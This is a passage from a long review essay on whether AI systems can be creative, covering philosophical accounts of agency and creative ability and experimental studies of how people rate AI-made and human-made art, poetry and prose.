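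Runco wants to update the standard definition of creativity, which he and Jaeger made famous, because AI can now satisfy it. Of the proposed additions, he finds authenticity and intentionality the most useful for distinguishing human creativity from the machine kind. He argues that AI output lacks both, even when it is original and effective. Pearson and colleagues quote him calling what machines do "pseudo-creativity", but in his short article on updating the definition he prefers "artificial creativity" and contrasts it with pseudo-creativity. The choice matters a little, because "pseudo" suggests a sham, while "artificial" could describe something real that people have made.

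Authenticity is the vaguer of his two additions. Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026) connect it with experience in *The authenticity gap*, arguing that generative AI approximates the surface features of authentic work but has no lived experience behind it. The philosopher Matravers makes a related claim about art in *There's no such thing as AI art*. He imagines moderately expert judges ranking AI imitations of Titian, Vivaldi and Agatha Christie alongside genuine works, and expects the imitations to do no better or worse. He still denies that a painting made without intention is art, because a human artist has something at stake in each decision and an AI does not. Matravers therefore grants nearly everything the argument from ratings needs for premise 1 but rejects its conclusion.

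The philosopher Matthew Kieran treats creativity as a virtue, at least in its best form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he thinks someone can be minimally creative for money or fame, but that exemplary creativity requires valuing creative work for its own sake. He relies on psychological research such as a 1973 study in which children made less creative drawings when offered a prize. A program that values nothing for its own sake could not be exemplary in his sense. It could still be minimally creative under this requirement, but not under the agency condition, which Kieran also endorses.

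Gaut agrees with Kieran that creativity requires agency, but disagrees with him about motives. In one study, psychology students invented more creative story titles when they were paid. Paul MacCready said he worked on human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. Gaut adds that someone who gives to charity only to look good isn't really generous, whereas someone who makes beautiful art only for fame is still creative. This seems right, so a machine's lack of noble motives isn't a good reason to call it uncreative.

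The Israeli computer scientist Amit Zoran argues in *More than we can make* (*AI & Society*, 2026) that creating matters partly because it changes the person who creates. As Neuroscience News' *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (2026) explains, a painter who spends years learning to paint also learns to see differently. Zoran's "decoupling thesis" is that AI lets people produce sophisticated works without that development, so someone can now have a detailed illustration without learning to draw. He thinks that people should therefore look for the value of creativity in what it does to artists, audiences and cultures, and that designers should judge AI tools by whether they encourage curiosity and exploration as well as by output quality. One of his examples, which The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study says AI is not killing art* describes, surrounds a tree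 with smells, tastes, projections, recorded sounds and AI-generated music so that visitors attend to the tree.

Zoran sets aside whether AI works qualify as art, and his thesis doesn't show that machines can't be creative. Practising scales changes a pianist without being creative, and an experienced songwriter may write a fine song in ten minutes without changing much. His point is about how the maker changes, which ratings don't measure. If two people submitted equally good pictures, one after ten years of training and the other after ten seconds of typing, a panel that saw only the pictures couldn't tell which of them had learned to see.

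### Having goals and being conscious

When people say that a machine has no intentions, they may mean that it has no conscious experience or that it has no goals. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

It is hard to maintain that all current systems lack goals. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes programs built on language models that split a programming task into smaller problems, test and correct their code, and return a solution only when it meets every requirement. These programs have goals in the ordinary sense in which a guided missile has a target. Several theorists whom Pearson and colleagues cite hold that being directed at a goal is enough for agency, even without consciousness.

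A defender can answer that the goals aren't the machine's own. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) observe in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* that creative systems generally can't explain why they create without eventually referring to their designer's values and goals. A portrait painter also works to other people's orders, but she has her own reasons for doing so, such as needing the rent or liking faces. Guckelsberger and colleagues propose a minimal model of intentional agency that doesn't take humans as the standard, so that researchers might build systems with reasons of their own.

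The dispute reaches a stalemate over whether agency requires consciousness. Pearson and colleagues say that by intentional agency, defenders of this view generally mean acting on consciously represented and desired goals, though Paul and Stokes's own statement of the condition mentions only intentional agency. The philosopher Tom McClelland, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, points out that a supporter of machine creativity loses "nothing" by denying that agency requires consciousness, while a defender can insist that it does.

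Boden's 2014 essay on whether machine creativity is a contradiction in terms only partly supports this view. Pearson and colleagues report that she credits AI with only "apparent" creativity and that her working definition excludes it, partly because of the role of emotion. But she treats this definition as one of many overlapping and competing uses of the word, and she leaves open that machines might one day become conscious and so qualify. She also doubts that artists usually act on conscious intentions, so she can't exclude machines only because they lack such intentions. By 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, she was willing to attribute creativity to natural processes, which implies that agency isn't necessary.

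How much the condition excludes depends on which argument for it one accepts. The spilled-paint example supports only the requirement that the result not be an accident, and a program that tests and revises its work until it succeeds can meet that requirement without being conscious. The praise argument requires responsibility, which takes more than having a goal. A thermostat has a target temperature, but it doesn't deserve praise for warming a room. A defender who wants to exclude every current machine therefore has to rely on the praise argument or on the intuition that Paul and Stokes's instinctive people aren't creative, and both are more open to dispute than the spilled-paint example.

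## The view that a machine can be creative without intentions

Some philosophers grant that current machines probably have no conscious intentions but call them creative anyway. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 handbook chapter, Langland-Hassan asks whether AI is creative in the everyday sense in which people call an adult "quite creative", which is a fairly low bar. In late 2023 he had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, write a twelve-line poem about whether AI is creative. He admits that a professional poet would probably think the poem bad, but he thinks it meets the standards of an average reader and takes it as strong initial evidence that such systems are creative.

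### A guitar tuned to a chord

Langland-Hassan's case against requiring intentions relies on what songwriters say about their work. Paul Simon tries not to think about what a song should say, because the lines he plans come out predictable. Neil Young stops as soon as he notices himself thinking and starts again when an idea arrives. If every creative idea needed an intention behind it, both men would be least creative at the moments they value most. These reports suggest that the best parts of a song can come from something other than the songwriter's purpose. They don't refute Gaut, who requires only some purpose, since Young does sit down to write a song.

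Young's songs are still not flukes, and Langland-Hassan explains why by comparing Young to a guitar tuned to an open chord. Anyone who strums the guitar gets a harmony. The harmony is no accident, because somebody tuned the strings, but the person strumming need not have planned it. In the same way, he says, Young's genes and experiences have tuned him to write a certain kind of song. Training tunes a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of its connections in response to its errors. The network's output for a prompt follows from that tuning, whether or not there is an intention.

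Langland-Hassan thinks it matters that networks learn. If a programmer wrote a list of if-then rules, he argues, the novelty would be in the list, because its author must already have had the interesting outputs in mind. That seems too strong, since Cohen wrote AARON's rules and still got colour schemes he wouldn't have dared to use.

Pearson and colleagues like the idea of tuning but find it too vague. A single good output could still be a fluke, or the first of a long series of near-identical ones. The guitar, for example, plays the same chord at every strum, and nobody calls it creative. They add that nobody would call a machine creative if it made one painting and then broke down. Langland-Hassan worries instead that a model trained on nearly every image on the internet may lack an individual character. He expects models trained on small, carefully chosen collections to give a stronger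 impression of one.

### Creative ability and its six signs

Pearson and colleagues try to repair the tuning account by returning to Boden's definition of creativity as an ability. They call a maker creative if the way its parts work together has already produced at least one new and valuable thing and could, other things being equal, produce more without relying on chance. They avoid the word "skill" because skills have to be learnt, and people call evolution and God creative although neither learnt to create.

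Nobody can observe an ability directly, so people infer it from evidence. Pearson and colleagues list six signs that support the inference, none of them necessary: repeated performance, controlled unpredictability, perceived intention, reflective understanding, design and responsiveness. They don't apply the signs one by one to an image generator, but doing so helps show what their account implies.

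Repeated performance is the easiest sign to check. A user who asks a generator such as Midjourney for a hundred different things, from a harbour at dusk to a fox in a waistcoat, will get a competent picture nearly every time, so luck doesn't explain the results. But if all the pictures have the same glossy light and a subject in the middle, they show only that the generator can reliably make one sort of picture.

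Pearson and colleagues look for controlled unpredictability because a maker that only follows rules will end up repeating itself, and one that acts wholly at random succeeds only by luck. Image generators do well by this standard. The common kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt, so a prompt for a harbour produces a different picture of a harbour each time. But the variety comes from a random number, and a user who fixes that number will usually get the same picture again. Pearson and colleagues also say that human input continually changes the weights of many systems, but developers normally freeze a model's weights before they release it.

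If a woman says she is going to draw a horse and then draws a good one, observers have reason to think she can draw horses. Perceived intention serves as evidence in this way without any theory of consciousness. The network that makes the picture doesn't state a plan beforehand, but many products include a language model that first expands the user's request into a fuller description. If the picture then matches the description, the system has done roughly what the woman did. Pearson and colleagues mention these built-in rewriters for a different purpose, to show how little of the result comes from the user.

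Reflective understanding means being able to explain afterwards how and why one made something. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain its poem, and it confidently listed artistic decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, although the poem rhymes AABB. A newer model would be much less likely to make that mistake, but a correct answer wouldn't show how the poem came about, because anyone can identify a rhyme scheme by reading the poem. A chatbot's comments on a picture its image generator has just made don't show how the picture came about either. People's explanations are also unreliable. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, cites research in which people gave reasons for preferring one of several identical products.

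Design counts as a sign of creativity because a system built to make new and valuable things is probably organized in a way that lets it do so. Engineers build image generators to make pictures that people like. It is less clear that they build them to make new pictures, since Song and Elgammal criticize training that rewards typical outputs. For most image generators, then, design is better evidence of value than of novelty.

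Responsiveness means adapting to obstacles. If a user tells a chatbot that its story isn't creative, it will try a different approach. Image generators that accept follow-up instructions can do the same. Pearson and colleagues also say that a GAN refines outputs that do not fit the prompt. This is not true of programs like CAN, which has no prompt and whose two networks adjust to each other only during training.

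An image generator does well on repeated performance, unpredictability and responsiveness, and rather badly on understanding. Pearson and colleagues call their account of the inference a sketch, and they give no weights for the signs and no threshold, so two people could agree about all six signs and still disagree about whether the generator is creative. But the account describes quite well how people judge one another. An art school that interviews applicants, for example, looks at their portfolios, asks what they were trying to do, and sets them a small task to see how they cope.

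### Flair without understanding

Gaut's flair is a stricter test. In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Helliwell argues that AI can pass it if skill can take the place of understanding. On the other requirements, Helliwell argues that the results aren't pure luck, because training shapes what image networks make of their random input. Nor is a trained network mechanically following a procedure, since nobody gives it explicit rules. For evaluation, Helliwell points to the discriminator in a GAN, which scores each picture. This last argument is the weakest, because developers usually set the discriminator aside after training, so the generator then produces pictures without any evaluation.

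Gaut also rules out mechanical search, such as that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining vast numbers of positions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a harder case. It searches too, but one network proposes promising moves and another evaluates the resulting positions, so it examines only a small part of what is possible. Its 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol was one that no human expert would have played, and Lee said it changed his mind about whether the program was creative. Helliwell doubts that Gaut can easily exclude AlphaGo but prefers to base her argument on image networks, which don't search at all.

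Gaut's stated reason for excluding computers is that they lack understanding. He relies on John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Helliwell points out that many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion. She also argues that skill doesn't require understanding, since great athletes often make poor coaches. But a tennis champion who can't teach still knows what a point is and why she wants to win it, so the example shows only that a person can be skilled without being able to explain the skill.

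In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. She accepts that following rules doesn't prevent creativity, since artists have often worked within strict rules, but she holds that only an agent can follow them creatively. She thinks the rules that make up generative AI only model certain functions of agency and cannot amount to real agency. Whether she is right depends on whether simulating agency is like simulating a storm, which makes nothing wet, or like simulating a calculation, which is itself a calculation.

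### The stalemate over agency

Disputes like this one tend to end in the stalemate that McClelland described, since each side can keep its own view of what agency requires. In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2024) argues that a minimal kind of agency, which involves being directed at an end and needs no intentional action, can satisfy the reasons for requiring agency. In her flair paper, she says that AI can act purposively but isn't an agent, because agents need intentions. The two papers describe much the same abilities and differ mostly in what she is willing to call an agent.

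Evidence about machine consciousness is unlikely to end the stalemate soon. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that the scientific evidence supports neither the view that consciousness needs a living body nor the view that the right software would be enough, and that the only justifiable position is agnosticism. If he is right, someone who believes that creativity requires consciousness isn't entitled to say that machines are uncreative, only that nobody can tell whether they are.

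Guckelsberger and colleagues respond to the argument by trying to give machines reasons of their own, rather than by removing intentions from the definition of creativity. They turn to enactive artificial intelligence, which models goals on those of living things. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it will die without food, so the goal belongs to the bacterium in a way that a thermostat's target doesn't belong to the thermostat. This standard requires far less than human consciousness. An image generator might easily pass Helliwell's minimal test, but it would probably fail this one, because nothing happens to it if its pictures are bad.

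### Jennings's creative autonomy

Kyle Jennings, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted an answer to the sceptic who says that a creative program is only an elaborate tool for its programmer's creativity. His answer asks for more than a reliable ability and less than conscious intention. A system has what Jennings calls creative autonomy if:

- it can judge how much it likes a work without asking anyone at the time;
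- it starts and guides changes to its own standards, without anyone telling it when or how;
- neither its judgements nor its changes are purely random.

A program could easily satisfy the first condition by learning its programmer's taste. But then it would only repeat that taste, and the programmer could change its standards through praise and criticism until she liked the result. Jennings therefore argues that an autonomous system needs to interact with many critics, whom it trusts to different degrees.

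Such a system might acquire a taste of its own when a critic's taste changes. Suppose it trusts a mentor four times as much as a rival and averages their opinions with those weights. (Jennings leaves the exact rule open.) The mentor would score one of its pictures 0.9 and the rival would score it 0.4, so the program's own score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and it stores the picture among its past successes. Later the mentor's taste changes and the mentor would give the picture only 0.3, so the program's score falls to 0.32. Jennings would build in a mechanical version of pride, which stops the average score of past successes from falling too far. The program must also keep accurate records of its critics' opinions, so it can't raise the score by recording that the mentor still likes the picture. But it can add a standard of its own that keeps the score up, and its taste is then more than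 a blend of other people's.

This was a sketch, and Jennings said it still needed a working demonstration. He also conceded that his system changes only in reaction to others, whereas people sometimes set out to change their standards. He granted, too, that a system can be hard to manipulate without acting with a purpose.

CAN satisfies the first condition during training, because its discriminator evaluates pictures without using anyone's opinion of them. The discriminator's standards change, but only to fit a fixed set of paintings and style labels that people supplied. An image generator with frozen weights can't change its standards at all. Helliwell (2022) made a similar assessment in *Art-ificial*, which sorts systems into five levels of autonomy, from a tool such as Photoshop's automatic selection to a system that decides for itself to make art. She thought Elgammal's AICAN arguably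 reached the fourth level, at which a program sets some of its own sub-goals, and that no system had reached the fifth.

It is reasonable to expect creative autonomy of a great artist, but not of everybody. An illustrator may work in the same house style for thirty years without revising her standards, and most people would still call her creative if her drawings stayed fresh. She would be showing what Boden calls exploratory creativity.

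### Clouds, black boxes and *Wuthering Heights*

The ability account may count too many things as creative. Stokes and Paul, whom Langland-Hassan quotes, use snowflakes as an example of something new and beautiful with no creative agent behind it. A cloud keeps producing intricate shapes, no two quite alike, which looks like repeated performance with controlled unpredictability. Pearson and colleagues can't consistently exclude the cloud for having no goal, because evolution has no goal either and they accept that it is creative. They gloss "goal-directed" as "non-random", and in that sense both evolution and the cloud qualify. Currie and Turner would say that selection responds to its surroundings. That is a real difference, but relying on it makes responsiveness necessary, and Pearson and colleagues say that none of the signs is necessary.

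Defenders of this view also say that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, people would call it creative on its record alone. Luck isn't much of a problem for them. If a box makes a good picture one time in a hundred, the chance of ten good ones in a row is one in 10²⁰, and anyone who saw such a run and credited the box would have made an honest mistake about its abilities. A harder case is a box that contains a thousand unknown paintings by a dead artist and releases them one at a time. Its record is perfect and isn't due to luck. The account excludes this box in principle, because the box isn't what made the paintings new and good. But no number of good pictures would reveal this, so somebody would have to look inside.

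An account of creativity that requires repeatability seems to exclude Emily Brontë, who published only one novel. Pearson and colleagues reply that *Wuthering Heights* consists of innumerable smaller creative feats, that Brontë planned it carefully, and that she would almost certainly have written other good things had she lived. This reply works for Brontë, but it undermines their example of the machine that makes one painting and breaks down, since a large painting can also contain many smaller feats.

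The ability account also doesn't fully resolve the question of praise. Langland-Hassan thinks people just happen to praise artists and see no sense in praising flukes, so praise needn't be part of what "creative" means. Pearson and colleagues find this too dismissive. They propose instead that people approve of creative makers because such makers tend to supply new and valuable things. People approve of a good orchard for much the same reason. But readers admire Brontë for the book she wrote, not for her expected output, and Pearson and colleagues don't explain why she earns praise as well as approval. The obvious answer, which Paul and Stokes gave, is that she was responsible for the book. That answer is compatible with the ability account if responsibility is a condition of praise and not of creativity.

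### "Creative AI" in books and newspapers

Pearson and colleagues reject the agency condition mainly because they think a theory of creativity should broadly fit the way people now use the word. They searched for the same phrases in the Google corpus of books and in News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines since 2010. "Creative AI" became more common in both.

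They call the results suggestive but not conclusive, for good reasons. The searches also pick up sentences that reject the idea and neutral reports of the debate, and a writer who uses the phrase approvingly may not have thought about it. They also want other languages studied, and they suspect that marketing may be shifting how people talk. There are two further problems. "Creative AI" often names a type of product, as "creative software" names programs for designers, without implying that the product has ideas. The news figures are also raw counts from years when journalists wrote more and more about AI of every kind, so the share of sentences about AI that call it creative would be a better measure.

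Surveys suggest that the public is more divided. In a 2022 study, Caterina Moruzzi found that people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and that the two ratings tended to go together. A defender of the agency condition would expect roughly this result, but it doesn't show that people check for agency before judging creativity. A more recent survey found that most Americans don't believe AI is conscious.

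Even a clear majority wouldn't settle the question. If usage decides what is creative, and usage has changed, then the version of AARON that Cohen ran in 1990 may have been uncreative then and creative now, although the program is the same. Pearson and colleagues could reply that only the word's meaning has changed. That reply is coherent, but it implies that the older philosophers were right about creativity in their sense of the word, and people can still ask whether a machine is creative in that sense.

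### What ratings can add

On the ability account, ratings are evidence of value, and a long run of good ratings is evidence of repeated performance. Ratings therefore carry more weight than they do on the agency condition, but different ratings matter. Suppose one program makes a single picture that scores 4.9 out of 5, and another makes a hundred pictures for a hundred different requests, and seventy of the pictures score 4 or more. There is much better evidence that the second program has an ability. CAN's 125 pictures are therefore a more useful sample than one famous canvas would be, provided nobody picked out the good ones first.

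Ratings give much less evidence about the other signs. Viewers who see only finished pictures don't learn whether the maker adapts to obstacles or can explain its choices. Jennings's argument about the single critic also applies when a developer trains an image generator on people's ratings. The raters become its one critic, so high scores from similar people show mainly that it has learnt their taste. That is a useful ability, but it gives little reason to think that the generator would do well with people whose taste it hadn't been trained on.

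## What people's ratings of machine-made art measure

A high rating shows that certain people liked a work when they rated it. Whether it shows anything more depends partly on what those people believed about the maker and partly on how the work came to suit their taste. Researchers study the effect of belief with two kinds of experiment. In a blind study, the experimenters don't tell raters whether a person or a machine made each work. In a labelled study, the experimenters do tell raters, often falsely. They usually attach the labels "human" and "AI" to the same works in turn, so that any difference in the scores, known as the label effect, must come from the label. In blind studies, machine-made works now usually score as well as human-made ones or better, except with expert judges of writing. In labelled studies, works labelled "human" usually score higher, whoever made them.

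### Blind ratings

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Image generators had produced 26 of them, and the other 24 were respected works by people, from old panel paintings to recent digital art. Readers then named a favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The median reader classified 60 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50. AI-made pictures were 55.6 percent of the favourites and 52.2 percent of the other pictures the same people judged, so readers chose them slightly more often than chance would predict. Six of the ten most popular favourites were AI-made.

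This is good evidence that machine-made pictures can please an audience as much as respected human ones. But the blog's author left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, so a typical picture from an image generator might do worse. People who take a test about AI art also probably like AI more than most people do.

Expertise makes a large difference in judging prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares literary passages by human writers and by language models, as judged by 28 people with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained judges favoured the human passages for quality by a factor of about eight, while the general readers favoured the AI passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a very similar comparison and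 adds models fine-tuned (trained further) on high-quality books. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judges thought the human passage was better written.

| Judges | Against AI working from a prompt | Against fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| General readers | 44.0% | 31.1% |

After the fine-tuning, the experts also preferred the machine's writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggests that the fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to tell machine writing from human writing. If so, the experts' earlier judgment rested partly on surface habits that a developer could train away.

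The trained judges also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On writing quality, it was 0.41 for the trained judges and 0.08 for the general readers. Amabile's panel method relies on agreement among judges, so by its standard the general readers' choices hardly measure quality and mostly show that people's tastes differ.

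For pictures, the known effects of expertise are smaller and concern people's ability to identify machine-made work more than their taste. Readers of the blog who described art as their job or greatest passion classified 66.9 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.0 percent for those with no familiarity with art. *Judging AI-generated paintings* also reports that the ability to tell the two kinds apart varies with art education.

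In earlier blind studies, viewers had also preferred machine-made pictures. For *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired each of 50 human paintings with an imitation of its style by DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI introduced in 2022. They asked 127 people which picture in each pair they liked more, without mentioning AI. People preferred the DALL·E 2 pictures, with an effect size (d) of 0.48. This is a difference measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. A separate group of 137 people, asked to find the computer's picture in each pair, did better than chance (d = 0.31). The second group most easily spotted the AI pictures that the first group liked most, so viewers may like some of the features that make a picture look machine-made.

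The first group didn't know that the experiment involved AI, so their ratings are one of the cleaner tests of taste. Van Hees and colleagues chose the pictures less fairly. DALL·E 2 produces several pictures for each prompt, and they picked one by comparing them with famous artists' work, while the human paintings were lesser known. They also showed every picture at 200 by 200 pixels, which hides brushwork. They found no link between liking the AI pictures and experience of art, but their participants were mostly students who rated their own knowledge of art history at about 30 out of 100, so the experiment could hardly have detected what experts prefer.

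In a 2024 experiment, Porter and Machery had people rate ten poems on 14 qualities, each from 1 to 7. Five poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. According to Chen and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, the 230 readers who weren't told who wrote the poems gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 for how good they were and the human poems 4.18. They also judged the AI poems to be human work 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the human poems. A plausible reason is that most people can follow a ChatGPT poem on a first reading, but not one by Chaucer or Eliot.

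### Guessing who made it

Hiding the maker's identity doesn't stop people from guessing it. Readers in the blog's test judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while people with other favourites judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, and a gap of 22.1 percentage points remained. The gap appeared for all 50 pictures. It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, so it can't come from people recognizing famous paintings they love. Self-described art experts showed it as strongly as everyone else.

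People who dislike AI art also tended to think a person had made the work they liked. Among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent picked an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80 percent of those believed a person had made it. In the poetry experiment, where readers rated each poem before guessing its author, each extra point for quality raised the chance that they would call the poem human by 11.5 percentage points.

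Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the link between enjoying a work and believing a person made it. People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their own enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Another impression, such as a sense that the work is deliberate, may produce both the enjoyment and the belief. Or people may just want their answers to match. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, though some participants' comments fit the idea that they treat enjoyment as a sign. When a comment on a poem mentioned qualities such as beauty, soul or emotion, the commenter had judged the poem human 90 percent of the time.

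If enjoying a picture leads viewers to believe that a person made it, a blind score measures their response to the picture itself. If the belief comes first and raises their enjoyment, part of an AI picture's score is credit for a human painter who doesn't exist. Even when experimenters withhold labels, many viewers will decide for themselves whether a person or an AI made each picture, unless they have no idea that AI is involved, as in the DALL·E 2 experiment.

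### Labelled ratings

The best summary of the label effect for pictures is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier experiments. Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University published it as *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). He sorted the effects by the kind of response that each experiment measured:

- **Perception**, such as how people see colour and shape: a small negative effect of the AI label (six studies).
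- **Feeling**, such as liking, beauty and awe: a small negative effect (27 studies).
- **Meaning**, such as profundity, skill and intent: a moderate negative effect (26 studies).

The effects varied a lot between studies, and de Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was stronger among older participants than younger ones, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. The evidence comes from experiments published up to September 2024, so it is of little use for judging how people respond now if they have since grown used to AI pictures.

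More recent experiments still find the effect. For *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), Wang, Cao and colleagues made 200 paintings with a Google image generator and kept 94 that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-made. In their first experiment, 65 people saw 40 of the paintings in pairs, with one painting in each pair labelled "human-created" and the other "AI-generated", and rated how much they liked each from 1 to 7. The paintings averaged 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label (d = −0.42). The researchers acknowledge that showing the two labels side by side probably enlarged the gap. The same people rated figurative paintings 0.84 points above abstract ones, a difference about twice as large as the label effect.

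In their second experiment, the effect was larger when people reflected on the paintings. One group of students saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and rated it on a first impression. Another group looked for at least five seconds and was told to think about the painting's meaning. The AI label lowered a painting's rating by 0.11 points in the first group and 0.45 points in the second. Most of this change came from the paintings labelled AI, whose average rating was 0.48 points lower in the second group than in the first. The average for paintings labelled human was only 0.15 points lower.

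Haverals (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had 556 people compare prose passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. The passages had no labels, true labels or false ones. The labels shifted people's judgements by 13.7 percentage points towards whatever they believed a human had written. When 13 AI models did the same task, the labels shifted their judgements by 34.3 points.

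Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for much of this work in *Humans versus AI*. They showed 149 people 30 AI-made paintings, randomly labelling each one "human-created" or "AI-created" for each person. The human label raised scores on all four measures, with effect sizes (d) of 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for how much money the painting would be worth. In a second experiment with 148 people, the label's effect on liking and beauty depended on how much effort people saw in a painting and how easily they could imagine a story in it. Its effect on profundity and worth depended more on their attitude to AI.

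Porter and Machery also tested labelled poems, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the AI poems' lead in blind ratings would remain if readers knew the source. Telling readers that a named poet rather than an AI program had written the poems raised quality scores by 0.81 points. The estimate assumes that a reader's own guess has the same effect as a label. Uninformed readers guessed "human" almost as often for the poets' poems as for the AI ones, so their guesses explain only about 0.05 points of the AI poems' 1.12-point lead. True labels, however, would give the poets the full 0.81 points and shrink the lead to about 0.26. Some of the 0.81 is probably due to the poets' fame, because the label named them. Even so, the AI poems seem to have led mainly because of their words, and most of that lead depended on readers not knowing who or what wrote them.

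### One impression or several

Questionnaires often ask separately about liking, beauty, profundity and creativity, and a researcher may report four high scores as four findings, though there is reason to suspect that they all reflect one overall opinion. Chen and colleagues describe the 14 poetry ratings, from beauty to wit, as strongly related, and higher scores on all 14 were associated with believing that a person wrote the poem. Lamb's team suspected the same of questionnaires used in computational creativity.

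Yet labelling a painting as machine-made affects some ratings more than others. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the effect was more than three times as large for worth as for liking, and De Rooij's pooled results show a larger effect on meaning than on feeling. If the ratings all reflected one opinion, the effect would be about the same size on every question. The ratings can still be correlated, just as height and weight go together across people even though a diet changes only weight. People usually find a painting they like profound too, but learning that a machine made it lowers their ratings of profundity much more than their ratings of liking.

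Wang and colleagues found a similar split in their third experiment, which had 127 participants. Half of them read a description of about thirty words beside each painting, covering what it showed and what it might suggest. With the descriptions, the gap in liking between the two labels shrank. According to their analysis, this was because the descriptions made the paintings more interesting, while pleasure contributed little.

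Ratings of creativity, like ratings of profundity, seem to depend a good deal on who people think made the work. *Defending humankind*, which covers four experiments with 1,708 people, reports that an AI label makes the same artwork seem less creative and that it then inspires less awe. A study that asks only about liking therefore measures the judgement that depends least on the maker. Many raters who give a work a high score for creativity without knowing its maker would revise that score if they learned that a machine made it.

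### Ratings of agency and creativity

In July 2021, Caterina Moruzzi ran a survey that suggests why people would revise it. She gave 161 people short descriptions of someone or something painting a picture or developing a vaccine (Moruzzi 2022, *Perceptions of Creativity in Artistic and Scientific Processes*). The maker was a person, an AI, two people, or a person working with an AI. In some versions the painter observed the picture and decided when to stop, and in others it picked colours and tools at random. Participants rated the creativity of the process from −3 to +3. Other things being equal, they rated the AI 0.88 points below a lone person for the painting and 1.00 point below for the vaccine. *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi 2022) reports that the more agency participants attributed to a maker, the more creative they thought the process was.

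The correlation may come from a general impression: someone impressed by a painter may give high marks for both, just as readers who like a poem tend to give it high marks for everything. Like the AI, two people working together received a low score, 0.68 points below one person working alone when the painting and vaccine results were combined, though few people would say that two people have less agency than one. Perhaps some participants were comparing every case with the familiar image of a solitary genius.

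The participants were recruited through academic newsletters, nearly all had been to university, and they answered before image generators became popular. Moruzzi (2023) acknowledges in her summary of *Creative Agents* that the results might be different now. The survey described makers without showing any work, and several participants objected. One wrote, "I'd need to see the result to tell how creative it is." But when Moruzzi asked which concepts they associated with creativity, 128 of the 161 participants chose novelty and only four chose pleasantness. Most blind studies ask about something much closer to pleasantness.

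### Generators trained to please

Machine-made pictures may also suit people's taste because developers have trained the machines to suit it. This can happen at several stages. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 2's pictures do well because the pictures it learned from include many that people generally find attractive. Developers also filter. In the later stages of training Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator released in 2022, its developers used only pictures to which an automatic scorer had given more than 5 out of 10, and the scorer had itself learned from people's ratings. Developers can then tune the finished generator on people's choices, usually like this:

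1. People see two pictures made for the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second network, the scorer, learns to give each picture a score that accounts for these choices.
3. The developers adjust the generator until its pictures get higher scores.

The usual model behind the second step says that the chance of picture a beating picture b is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

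P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

Here s(a) and s(b) are the scores. The chance is 50 percent if they are equal, 73 percent if a leads by 1, 88 percent if it leads by 2, and 95 percent if it leads by 3. The scorer learns the scores from people's choices. If 73 people out of 100 prefer a harbour at dusk to a harbour at noon, it learns to score the dusk picture about 1 higher. Only differences count, so the scores 1 and 0 mean the same as 101 and 100. A score therefore can't show that a picture is good, only that people would tend to choose it over a picture with a lower score.

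Suppose that tuning raises the generator's average score by 2. If the scorer is accurate, similar people will prefer a tuned picture to an untuned one about 88 percent of the time. If a researcher then recruits such people and finds that they prefer the tuned pictures, the result mostly confirms that the training worked, not that the machine is creative.

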